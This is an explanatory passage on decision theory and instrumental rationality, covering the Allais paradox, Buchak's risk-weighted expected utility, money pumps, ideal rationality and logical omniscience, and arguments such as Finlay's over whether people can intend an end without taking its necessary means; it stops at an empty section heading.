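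This contradicts the earlier result, and the table shows that the conflict comes from the independence axiom. A and B have the same prize on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. Independence therefore requires people to choose based only on the other eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

The contradiction is a problem for both realists and constructivists, because it depends only on the two preferences, not on what utility is. They have to say either that most people are irrational here or that the theory is wrong.

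Buchak thinks expected utility theory is wrong because it treats two different reasons for caution as one. She imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, and Bob, who would get as much pleasure from a second $50 as from the first but would rather be sure of having something. Both would take $50 over a coin toss for $100. The theory can explain this only by assigning both of them a utility function on which the second $50 is worth less than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

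Explaining all caution in this way also has strange consequences for larger bets. Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she was, then she must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion.

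### Buchak's risk function

Buchak's remedy is to add a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. An agent who knows how much she values each outcome and how likely it is must still decide how far she will accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Buchak represents this attitude by a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If a gamble has a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, which has probability p, then its risk-weighted expected utility is

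REU = u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)].

The agent starts with the worst she could get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) illustrates the difference with an example. Someone wants only muffins and values each one equally, so her utility is the number of muffins she has. She can keep 40 muffins or trade them for a coin toss that wins her 100 or nothing. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so an expected utility maximiser would make the trade. But if her risk function is r(p) = p², the toss is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100 = 25, and she keeps her 40 muffins. Using p² amounts to valuing a gamble as if she had to play it twice and accept the worse result, which here would be 100 only a quarter of the time.

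For gambles with more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that better outcome. Take a gamble with a one-half chance of $1, a one-quarter chance of $2 and a one-quarter chance of $4, and suppose that utility equals the number of dollars. Its risk-weighted value is 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) × 2, which is 1.375 if r(p) = p². Its expected utility is 2.

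The same risk function can account for the Allais choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then A is worth 1 and B is worth (0.99)² × 1 + (0.10)² × 1 = 0.9901, so A is slightly better. C is worth (0.11)² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth (0.10)² × 2 = 0.02, so D is better. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D.

Buchak argues that someone with such a risk function is still taking means to her ends. The function describes her strategy for getting what she wants. It isn't a belief that things will go badly, since her probabilities stay the same, or a desire for safety alongside her desire for muffins. In Buchak's view, expected utility theory includes such a strategy too, but requires everyone to use r(p) = p without adequate justification.

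As Easwaran explains, Buchak thinks means-ends reasoning requires every possible improvement in a gamble to count in its favour, though not in proportion to its probability. A person who considers only the worst possible outcome breaks this rule, because she would see no advantage in a gamble with the same worst outcome as another but better prizes otherwise. Easwaran's own theory allows the worst outcome to have infinite weight while the others still count for something, so even an extremely cautious person would choose the gamble with the better prizes.

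Thoma is sympathetic to Buchak's permissiveness but doubts that the formula is very useful over a lifetime. Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, which have an expected gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5 per cent chance of losing money. If r(p) = p² and he values every dollar equally, the formula fits both choices: a single toss is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars, while the series is worth roughly 4,150.

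But people face risky choices throughout their lives. If the colleague treated each toss as part of one long series, and stuck to his plan, he would accept nearly all the bets that an expected utility maximiser would, whereas he would refuse them all if he considered them one at a time. So Buchak's theory either has much the same implications as expected utility theory, which it was meant to replace, or has implications that depend heavily on how he happens to group his choices.

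### Money pumps

Those who defend the axioms as norms about means usually argue that an agent who violates them will lose something she wants. Thoma illustrates this with someone choosing among three flats at the same rent:

- The garden flat has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a 5-minute commute.
- The lake flat has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and a 60-minute commute.
- The wall flat has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute.

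Suppose a woman prefers the lake flat to the garden flat because it is bigger and has a lovely view. She prefers the wall flat to the lake flat because it is bigger still and closer to work. But she prefers the garden flat to the wall flat because it is even closer to work and has a better view. Each preference seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle and so violate transitivity.

Suppose a rental agency offers her the garden flat, then lets her swap it for the lake flat, and that for the wall flat. Finally, it offers her the garden flat again for $25. If she prefers it to the wall flat by enough to pay, she ends up with the flat she was first offered and $25 less. The agency could then repeat the cycle, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can defend each of the axioms of expected utility theory. He claims to have compelling money pumps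 for completeness, transitivity and independence, but treats continuity differently.

Thoma agrees that the flat-hunter has done badly, but concludes that the standard for judging her must be an agent's desires for particular things, such as space, a short commute and money, and not preferences among complete outcomes. When she ends up in the garden flat with $25 less, she would prefer the garden flat without the fee. But if she had stopped at the wall flat, there would also have been an outcome she preferred, so her preferences give no reason to call the first ending foolish and the second acceptable. Her desires do give a reason, because in the first ending she has given up money, which she wants, and got nothing for it.

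This explains what is wrong with paying the fee, but it weakens the case for transitivity. The flat-hunter's desires may not determine how many minutes of commuting a lake view is worth. Several rankings of the flats would then fit her desires, and she need not act on her current preference at every step. She can keep her cyclical preferences, refuse the last swap and live in the wall flat without losing any money. Thoma argues that the money pump seemed to prove more only because its defenders change standards. They judge her by her preferences when they assume that she must make each swap, and by her desires when they count the result as a loss.

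The money pump does work against someone who also wants her choice dispositions to stay stable over time and regardless of what other options are available. She could escape it by changing her mind at the right moment, but that would frustrate her desire for stability, so her best solution is a settled ranking. Thoma thinks this desire is common and quite sensible, but instrumental rationality can't require anyone to have it.

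In a 2016 paper, Gustafsson offered a simpler argument that needs no series of swaps. If the flat-hunter has to choose among all three flats at once, she will prefer another flat to whichever one she takes, so she can't follow the rule of choosing an option to which she prefers no other. Thoma answers that this rule makes sense only for people whose preferences already form a ranking, so it can't be used to show that everyone's should. Someone without a ranking could follow a different rule, such as Thomas Schwartz's, which lets her take any of the three flats but not a fourth that she likes less than all of them.

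Refusing the last swap is harder to defend if the flat-hunter has forgotten the earlier offers or can't foresee the later ones. A stable ranking would protect her without her having to keep track of them. This is a good practical reason for most people to have one, but only because their memory and foresight are poor, and the axioms were supposed to apply to agents without those limits too. Gustafsson also devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, the policy of carrying out a plan even when one's preferences at the time favour something else. That argument is important here because resolute choice is one way Thoma's agents avoid the pump.

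People with the Allais preferences can avoid a similar trap in the same way. Thoma imagines Rory, who prefers D to C but will learn whether the winning ticket is among tickets 90 to 100 before he has to choose. If it is, he will choose between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. He knows that he will then take the certain million, which amounts to choosing C, so he would now pay a small fee to bind himself to D. But he could have D for free by waiting and then choosing the gamble, so whichever ticket wins, the fee leaves him with less money than he could have had. Thoma accepts that paying it is irrational. But Rory can avoid paying by planning to take the gamble and then doing so, without giving up the preferences that violate independence.

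Thoma does endorse a much weaker principle that applies to everyone. Nobody should choose an act if an alternative would turn out the same in every state of the world, except for giving her more of something she wants in at least one. For example, Ines should accept a stranger's offer to give her a free coffee if it rains, provided she would like one. Even this principle assumes that her basic desires are for outcomes. If she cared about certainty for its own sake, she might decline because accepting would make her day less predictable.

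### How finely to describe outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also reply that people like Rory don't violate the axioms at all, because the table leaves out something they care about. This is surely right in some cases. Suppose you have a 99 per cent chance of a trip to Venice, and if you miss out you will either watch a film about Venice or sit at home bored. You would normally choose the film, but after missing the trip you might choose boredom, because the film would remind you of what you had lost. Your preferences seem to violate independence, but the violation disappears if we distinguish watching the film from watching it while bitterly disappointed.

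Disappointment doesn't seem to explain every case. Thoma points out that one can imagine someone who wants only money and still has the Allais preferences. Pettigrew's proposal covers this person too, because it includes in each outcome the gamble that led to it, so winning nothing from B is a different outcome from winning nothing from D. Suppose that the first has a utility of −20 and the second 0, while $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, whichever gamble they come from. B then has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.89, which is less than A's 1, and D still beats C by 0.20 to 0.11. The Allais preferences now maximise expected utility, and Pettigrew argues that the same method can accommodate the attitudes to risk that Buchak's theory allows.

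This method can explain away too many violations of the axioms. Independence relates a person's preferences about different gambles that share an outcome. If every outcome includes the gamble it came from, no two gambles share one, and no choices that anyone could actually make would violate the axiom. The same problem arises for transitivity. The flat-hunter could distinguish "the garden flat when the alternative is the lake flat" from "the garden flat when the alternative is the wall flat". Her ranking, from best to worst, would then be the garden flat when the alternative is the wall flat, the wall flat, the lake flat, and the garden flat when the alternative is the lake flat. This ranking has no cycle. If anyone can do this with any preferences, expected utility theory rules nothing out and can't guide anyone's choice of means.

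Several philosophers have therefore proposed limits on redescription. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. It seems irrational to care which flat the garden flat was compared with, so the flat-hunter's preferences would still be cyclic. But to apply this rule to the Allais choices, one must first decide whether it is reasonable to find winning nothing worse after turning down a certain million. That decision depends on what is worth caring about, so a theory that relies on it is no longer only about means.

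Philip Pettit's rule avoids this by counting two outcomes as different if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, as long as her caring isn't itself defined by her preferences among outcomes. This fits Thoma's view that desires for particular things are the basic standard. It also means that the Allais preferences of the person who wants only money violate independence, and redescribing the outcomes can't change that. Showing that his preferences are irrational would require an argument that everyone should satisfy independence. Pettigrew's redescription doesn't supply one, because it assumes independence and then describes the outcomes to fit.

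## What would it take to be ideally rational?

Decision theorists meant their axioms to apply even to an agent with perfect memory and foresight. An ideally rational agent is an imagined agent that meets these and all other requirements of rationality, without limits of logic, memory, time or will. Philosophers disagree about what the requirements are, but most versions of the ideal include some or all of these conditions:

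- The agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.
- It is certain of every logical truth.
- Its preferences are complete and transitive.
- It knows what it believes, prefers and intends.
- It always intends to do what it judges that it ought to do.

### Coherent probabilities

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, lists three laws for credences: no credence is below 0, every necessary truth has a credence of 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

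Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain on the day of her marathon and 0.41 that it won't. It must either rain or not, so these should add up to 1. If she buys every bet that looks favourable by her own credences, she will pay $59.80 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $40.80 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she will spend $100.60 to get $100. Many philosophers doubt that the lost 60 cents explains why she is irrational, since she will probably never meet a bookmaker who knows her credences. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that these philosophers think such bets only reveal a conflict that already existed between her credences.

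It is less clear that an ideal agent's outright beliefs must all be consistent. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems sensible. Her credences may also be coherent. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99 per cent sure of each, she should be only about 5 per cent sure that they are all true.

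### A bet on a digit of pi

The law about necessary truths is the controversial one. In 1967 Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with his theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose a bookmaker offers Ines a ticket that pays $100 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is 7. She has no idea what the digit is, so she gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1 and would pay up to $10 for the ticket. This seems reasonable, but by the second law her credence that the digit is 7 should be either 1 or 0, because the digit could not have been different.

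Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because coherent credences seem to require certainty of every logical truth. The digits of pi belong to arithmetic, which most people don't count as part of logic, but Smithies sees no good reason to stop at logic. He thinks the case for omniscience extends to other truths that we can establish by reasoning alone.

Ian Hacking proposed a solution in the same year, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops it. The usual argument against Ines is that if the digit is 3, her ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so she has bought a guaranteed loss. Hacking thought the relevant worlds are instead the ones she hasn't yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. She hasn't ruled out a world in which the digit is 7, so she can rationally buy the ticket. Her credences must still be coherent across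 the worlds she has left. If she gave each of the ten digits a credence of 0.2, she would be incoherent, because she knows that exactly one of them is right.

Pettigrew adds a test for when this sort of ignorance is irrational. Suppose the ticket costs $5 and Ines cares only about money. If she buys it without calculating, her expected gain is 0.1 × $100 − $5 = $5. If she calculates first, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a 7 and gaining $95, and otherwise she keeps her money, so her expected gain is $9.50. Calculating is therefore worth $4.50 to her, and she can be criticized for skipping it only if it would cost her less than that. An agent with unlimited computing power loses nothing by calculating and can expect to make better decisions and have more accurate credences if it does, so Pettigrew concludes that it should know every logical truth. It need not know every empirical truth,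 because even this agent may have to give something up to get evidence about the world.

Smithies defends the same asymmetry by imagining a demon that controls what seems true to people. If the demon gives someone false experiences of her surroundings, she can be wrong about nearly everything around her and still be fully rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her, it damages her rationality. Smithies takes it to be true that an ideal agent would be logically omniscient, rather than a convenient falsehood like the assumption, in some ecological models, that the size of an animal population varies continuously. He allows that ordinary standards of rationality, which account for human limitations, permit some ignorance of logic.

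Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even an agent who never makes mistakes in logic should sometimes be unsure of a logical truth. In his example, Dr Smart writes out a flawless proof and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. The drug had no effect, but she has no reason to think herself immune, so it seems dogmatic for her to remain certain. Smithies answers that if she is an ideal agent, she should doubt the quality of her reasoning but remain certain of the conclusion. Skipper objects that she would then have to believe she had reached the truth by luck. One could avoid the problem by stipulating that ideal agents know they are infallible, but few philosophers think that ideal agents must know every empirical fact about themselves, and their infallibility is such a fact.

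### Grand worlds and small worlds

An agent also has to decide how much detail to include in a decision problem. In Thoma's example, the woman who might spend a year on a boat considered only whether it was seaworthy. Savage wanted the description of an outcome to include everything that might happen to the person. The philosopher James M. Joyce calls an outcome underspecified if the agent would rather have it with some further circumstance than without it. "A year on a boat with no storm damage" is underspecified because the woman would enjoy the year more if she had enough money. A full description of her problem would distinguish every amount of money she might have, and everything else that matters to her. Savage called this a grand-world problem. Real people solve small-world problems, which lump many possibilities together.

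Lumping does no harm if the agent evaluates the lumps correctly. The woman gave the year a utility of 200 if the boat was seaworthy. Suppose that year is worth 240 if she has enough money and 120 if she does not. Then 200 is the right average if she has a two-in-three chance of having enough. If her chance is only one in three, the average is 160. The expected utility of living on the boat then falls from 110 to 90, and she should stay at home, which is worth 100.

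Joyce holds that an agent is rational to use the small problem to the extent that she is justified in believing she would reach the same solution in the grand one. He argues that anyone who evaluates the lumped-together possibilities correctly meets this condition in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where an act's expected utility doesn't depend on how finely she divides the possibilities, as it can in Savage's version. Thoma thinks people may sometimes settle for a solution that is merely close enough, to save effort in deliberating. This reason wouldn't apply to an ideal agent, who could deliberate without effort.

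### Must an ideal agent rank everything?

To solve a grand-world problem, an agent needs preferences among an enormous number of outcomes. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that people have them. He describes an experiment in which students chose between two jobs, one paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and the other paying $36,500 with 5 days' holiday. Most chose the better-paid job. But when the students were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the first job, most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. They seem to have constructed their preferences as they answered each question.

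Kim adds that nobody can grasp a complete description of what might happen to them. He compares asking people for coherent preferences among such descriptions to asking them for a consistent ranking of sounds that only dogs can hear. This is a good reason to excuse people, but not an ideal agent, which could grasp the descriptions.

A better argument for allowing an ideal agent to have incomplete preferences is that some gaps would remain even after perfect reflection. Suppose the Resistance offers Sartre's young man a pair of warm boots. He would rather join with the boots than without them. If he had been exactly indifferent between joining and staying with his mother, the boots would make him prefer joining. They plainly don't, so he was not indifferent, and he had no preference either. He has no rate at which he would trade his mother's needs against his country's. Better logic would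 not give him one, and he may already know everything relevant about both lives.

Defenders of completeness reply with a money pump. Suppose a man has a place in the Resistance that comes with boots, and someone offers to let him stay with his mother instead. He has no preference against the swap, so he may agree. For the same reason, he may then agree to swap staying with his mother for a place in the Resistance without boots, which is worse than what he had at the start.

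But the young man didn't have to make either swap. An agent with perfect memory can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Gustafsson's case against resolute choice also counts against this policy, but the young man can follow it without losing anything he wants. If Thoma is right to judge agents by their desires for particular things, an ideal agent can leave some options unranked. It should still never choose an option when it prefers another available one. If her defence of the flat-hunter succeeds, an ideal agent's preferences don't have to be transitive either, although Kiesewetter and Worsnip list cyclical preferences as a plausible example of incoherence.

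### Self-knowledge and judgement

It isn't obvious that self-knowledge is part of rationality. What an agent intends is a contingent fact, and ideal agents can be ignorant of many contingent facts. The best reason for including self-knowledge is that people can often keep up an incoherent combination of attitudes only as long as they overlook part of it. Worsnip has proposed that being hard to sustain in full, reflective self-knowledge is what all incoherent combinations have in common. Suppose a man believes that he can go shopping today only if he gets on his bike now. He is fully aware that he doesn't intend to get on it, and he isn't disposed to change his mind about anything. Worsnip would say that he arguably doesn't intend to go shopping.

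The final condition rules out akrasia, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe as believing that one ought, all things considered, to do something without intending to do it. They imagine Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If the condition has wide scope, she can satisfy it by dropping this belief, which would be much better than forming the intention to act on it.

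Some philosophers deny that akrasia is always irrational, because people's judgements about what they ought to do can be worse than their impulses. This is a good reason not to impose the condition on Ava as she is, but it hardly applies to an agent that always judges well on its evidence. The condition covers only what an agent intends, so an ideally rational runner could still trip.

### What the ideal does not include

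If the woman moves onto the boat and it turns out not to be seaworthy, she gets a utility of 20 when she could have had 100. Her choice was still rational, given that she thought the chances were even. Pettigrew thinks anyone who criticises such a choice confuses the best thing to do with the rational thing to do. An ideal agent can have bad luck, and can have false beliefs if its evidence is misleading.

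On the instrumental view, an ideally rational agent can have terrible ends. Thoma notes that expected utility theory rules out only certain combinations of preferences, whatever the preferences are about. Those who think some ends are irrational in themselves, as many Kantians do, must therefore regard it as an incomplete theory of practical rationality at best.

### The fully informed adviser

Other philosophers idealise what an agent knows as well as how she reasons. They want to explain what is good for her, or what she has reason to do, by what she would want in better circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals for these circumstances. Michael Smith requires that the agent have full information, or at least no relevant false beliefs, while Williams requires that she deliberate faultlessly from her existing motivations.

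In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and has no defects of instrumental rationality. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and Railton thinks this preference reflects what is actually good for Lonnie.

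Lonnie-Plus's wants for himself would be a poor guide. For example, he has no use for more information, but Lonnie badly needs some. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains the same point with an example Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that she feels like hitting her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent. A fully rational adviser would therefore want her to leave the court and calm down.

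The adviser must also decide which of the agent's desires to respect. Tubert proposes holding fixed those the agent didn't reach by reasoning from other desires, such as a sudden wish to spend the day at the beach. The adviser can reject a desire to take the number 5 bus that the agent has only because she wrongly believes the bus goes to the beach.

Lonnie's choice of milk may be perfectly coherent. If he believes that milk will settle his stomach, and he wants nothing more than that, he maximises expected utility by drinking it. His adviser would still find fault with the choice, so an agent can be ideally rational in the decision theorist's sense and yet need advice about means.

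The adviser is also harder to define than the coherent agent. Railton admits that what Lonnie-Plus would want may be indefinite if it depends on the order in which he learned things. Railton also accepts that some people might have an objective interest in things that others find repulsive, so even full information does not guarantee good ends.

### Taking the means or dropping the end

The conditions on logic, self-knowledge and judgement, together with an assumption about futile intentions, imply that an ideal agent is means-end coherent. One could also argue that an ideal agent is means-end coherent because it meets every requirement of rationality, but that would not persuade anyone who doubts, as Raz does, that there is a separate requirement about means.

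Suppose an ideal agent intends an end, E, and believes it will achieve E only if it now intends to do M, but doesn't intend to do M.

1. It knows its own attitudes, so it knows that it intends E and doesn't intend M.
2. It infers that, as things stand, it will not achieve E.
3. It sees that keeping the intention to achieve E without intending M would take up time and attention for nothing. Giving up E would be better, and intending M might be better still.
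4. It judges that it ought not to leave things as they are.
5. Its intentions follow its judgement, so it either intends M or gives up E.

An agent with unlimited time would do all this at once, so it would never be in the incoherent state. Whether it took the means or dropped the end would depend on its preferences. If it had no preference between the two, it could do either, since keeping the end without taking the means would still be worse than dropping the end.

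The third step relies on the assumption about futile intentions, which is not always true. Intending to run a marathon might keep Ines cheerful all summer even if she never registered. But she is presumably cheerful because she expects to run, and an ideal agent would already have concluded that it won't run. A harder case is an eccentric billionaire who pays people to have futile intentions. To handle that case, one would have to fall back on Worsnip's suggestion that an agent so fully aware of its position no longer counts as intending the end.

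The derivation avoids most of the disputes about the ideal, because the inference in its second step is far easier than calculating a digit of pi, and the argument does not depend on complete preferences or on any particular attitude to risk. Leaving aside the billionaire case, an agent that intends an end but refuses a means it believes necessary has overlooked one of its own attitudes, missed an easy inference, misjudged what to do, or failed to act on its judgement. An ideally rational agent cannot do any of these. An ideally rational Ines could still miss the October marathon, but only for some other reason, such as having misleading evidence that registration closed on Sunday or deciding that she no longer wanted to run.

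## If an agent does not take the means, did it really have the end?

An ideally rational agent never intends an end while failing to intend a means that it believes necessary, and some philosophers think that no other agent does either. Suppose Ines knew that registration for her marathon closed at noon on Friday, but she didn't register. One friend says that she meant to run and let herself down. Another says that she can't really have meant to run, or she would have registered. If the second friend's explanation is right in every such case, nobody is ever means-end incoherent, so nobody ever violates a norm of means-end rationality.

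The argument for this view is short:

1. An agent's ends are whatever its behaviour pursues.
2. An agent that knowingly skips a necessary means to something isn't pursuing it.
3. Therefore, an agent that knowingly skips a necessary means doesn't have the end.

People who skip a means out of ignorance are not a counterexample. If Ines mistakenly thought registration closed on Sunday, she could miss the deadline while still pursuing her goal of running the marathon.

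### Reading ends off behaviour

Economists who accept revealed preference hold something close to the first premise. In their view, preferring X to Y is simply choosing X over Y, or being disposed to. If utility merely summarises such preferences, whatever a person chooses has the most utility for her. Amartya Sen remarked that on these definitions "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency".

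Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that even choices that look inconsistent do not show that an agent is irrational. He imagines Arnold at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then pays for the sauna, the swimming pool and finally the Jacuzzi again. Like the victim of a money pump, he has spent three more dollars to return to where he started, but nobody would call him irrational, because he wanted some time in each room. An observer who sees only behaviour could not call the flat-hunter who pays to return to the garden flat irrational either, because she may have wanted to hold each lease for a while.

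Economists nonetheless have a good reason to define preference by choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and that researchers have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice can cover all of these cases without specifying the mental processes behind them. But Thoma thinks there is more to motivation than choices. She holds that good explanations of what people do cite broad desires, such as a desire to drink some coffee, which an observer can infer from a pattern of choices. On this view, a person can have an end that some of their choices fail to serve. So one can use "preference" to mean choice without accepting the argument's first premise, which is about ends.

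A simple reading of Hume leads to the same conclusion as revealed preference. Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, takes Hume to identify a person's end with what the person wants most, and to judge that by what the person does. Hubin doubts that Hume believed this. Hume wrote that people sometimes choose means "insufficient for the design'd end", which they couldn't do if their ends were whatever their conduct achieved. But that passage is about people who are wrong about causes, not people who knowingly fail to take the means.

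### A norm that nobody can break

Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view, objects that if anything we do counts as following the instrumental principle, the principle can't guide us. She thinks Humeans can't easily answer this objection. They could say that a person's ends are what he really wants, which may differ from what he is about to do. But they would need a further rule that people ought to pursue what they really want, which is not a rule about taking means. She concludes that people can be required to take means only if other norms direct them to adopt certain ends.

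Hubin answers that the supposedly further rule is just the Humean theory restated. He divides that theory into the claim that reasons pass from ends to means, which nearly everyone accepts, and the claim that reasons originate in what the agent desires or values. The second claim goes beyond the first, but Humeans have always held both. This seems right as a defence of their consistency, although it won't persuade anyone who doubts that valuing something gives a person a reason to pursue it.

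He does share Korsgaard's worry about empty norms, which he illustrates with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king can't tolerate disobedience, so he changes his orders to fit what happens. He forbids the little prince to yawn, and when the prince says he can't help it, the king orders him to yawn. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises one for the time the sun will set anyway. Nobody ever disobeys the king, but he has no influence on what anyone does.

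Hubin thinks the king's mistake is that he fits his commands to what he expects people to do anyway, not that nobody could disobey him. People can follow a norm that they couldn't have broken. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. A participant who refused because he would not harm an innocent person was following a norm against harm, although pressing the button would have harmed nobody. If Hubin is right, Korsgaard's objection should be restated to say that revealed preference theory empties the instrumental principle of content because it assigns people whatever preferences fit their choices, as the king gives whatever orders fit his subjects' behaviour.

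Humeans can avoid the king's mistake if they don't define ends by behaviour. Hubin's example is Amelia, who doesn't want conflict with her overbearing mother but keeps saying things that provoke it. She speaks voluntarily, but conflict is not her end, so a Humean can tell her that she has a reason to stop. In another version, Amelia holds her tongue because she thinks harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her would work. She is pursuing harmony, but it doesn't serve what she wants most. These examples show that advice about means can correct people, but not that anyone knowingly skips a necessary means, since Amelia may not notice the effect of her remarks in the first version and has a false belief in the second.

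Hubin (1999) goes further in *What's Special About Humeanism*. He says people sometimes have no motivation to do even what they judge they have most reason to do, and that the possibility of such irrationality "seems undeniable".

### What kind of error must be possible?

Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, examined the demand that agents be able to violate the norms that apply to them. Fix (2019), in *The Error Condition*, sets out three versions of the demand that Lavin distinguished:

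- Logical: some kind of action would violate the norm, whether or not this particular agent could perform it.
- Weak: this agent could perform such an action, for whatever reason, including a mistaken belief.
- Strong: this agent could perform such an action through a genuinely practical error, one that doesn't derive from any defect in her thinking about the facts.

Lavin rejected the strong version, partly because it implies that the norm wouldn't apply to a perfectly rational agent, which always acts correctly. He also thought it conflicted with the Kantian idea that norms of action come from what it is to act. According to that idea, the ability to act consists partly in the ability to follow the instrumental principle. If it also consisted partly in the ability to violate the principle, nothing about acting would favour following the principle over violating it.

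In the *Groundwork*, Kant held that a perfectly good will would be under the same laws as ours, but that these laws would not be imperatives for it because it would follow them of its own accord. He reserved "ought" for imperfect wills, which may fail to do what reason requires.

Fix thinks the conflict Lavin found arises from assuming that making an error takes a special ability. Suppose a woman adds 36 and 18 and gets 2. She has used her ability to add badly, rather than used a separate ability to get sums wrong. Similarly, a person who fails to take the means to her end has imperfectly exercised her ability to act.

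The sum also illustrates the problem with inferring ends from behaviour, because 2 is the right answer if the woman was dividing. An observer who inferred her task from her answer would conclude that she had divided correctly, and using this method he would rarely catch anyone making an arithmetic mistake. To see her error, he needs other evidence that she was adding, such as a plus sign on the page.

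### Finlay's dilemma

None of this would save the instrumental principle if no agent whatever could have an end without taking the means. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), argues that this is our situation, without relying on revealed preference. He says that a genuine command of reason must pass two tests. It must be possible to violate, and it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He considers several versions of the norm and finds that each fails one of the tests:

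| What the norm would require | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Take the necessary means to whatever you desire | Unreasonable. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it, he should give up the plan. |
| Take the necessary means, or stop desiring the end | Unreasonable. Someone may value world peace and believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it. He need not stop valuing it. |
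| Take the necessary means to anything you once resolved on and never consciously gave up | Unreasonable. A father may have resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables. He isn't irrational to make his daughter eat hers. |
| Intend the means you believe necessary, or stop intending the end | Reasonable, but impossible to violate. |

The last version is essentially the wide reading of means-end rationality. Finlay's argument that nobody can violate it starts from the premise that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and so to intend to do whatever that takes. Broome accepts this premise. But it doesn't follow that a person intends the particular act she believes to be necessary, because people don't intend everything they know they are doing. For example, someone who turns on the light to avoid stepping on a kitten may know that he will startle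 the fish, but he doesn't intend to.

Finlay explains the difference by what the man would do if the switch didn't work. He would look for another way to light the room, but not for another way to startle the fish. As long as he believes that he must light the room to see the kitten, his efforts to do whatever seeing the kitten takes will be efforts to light the room. In Finlay's view, that is all it is to intend to light the room. He concludes that the connection between intending the end and intending the means is a matter of logic, so nobody can violate the instrumental norm. He thinks this is why the norm seems so obviously correct.

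Finlay then has to explain cases in which people seem to intend an end without taking the necessary means. A smoker who has resolved to quit can have a cigarette today and still quit tomorrow, so refusing this cigarette is not a necessary means to quitting. Suppose instead that he has resolved never to smoke again after a certain moment. Finlay can't imagine him lighting up after that moment while still intending never to do so. He finds it more plausible that the smoker has abandoned the resolution, replaced it with a new one, or deceived himself, perhaps by thinking that the moment hasn't yet arrived in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror. Finlay says she is no longer resolved to ride as she walks away.

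He thinks we can still call people irrational. A footballer who loses his temper and commits a foul that costs his team the match has acted on a fleeting passion against his stable desires, and that may be what we mean by "irrational". He also accepts advice about means, such as "If you want to see a defence of rationalism, you should read Korsgaard." This is advice on how someone can get what she wants, and it would be true even if she had never heard of Korsgaard.

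Finlay's examples show that people who seem to be failing to pursue an end have often given it up. He also claims that an intention can't exist, even briefly, without directing the agent's efforts towards the means, but this is more doubtful.

### Dispositions and commitments

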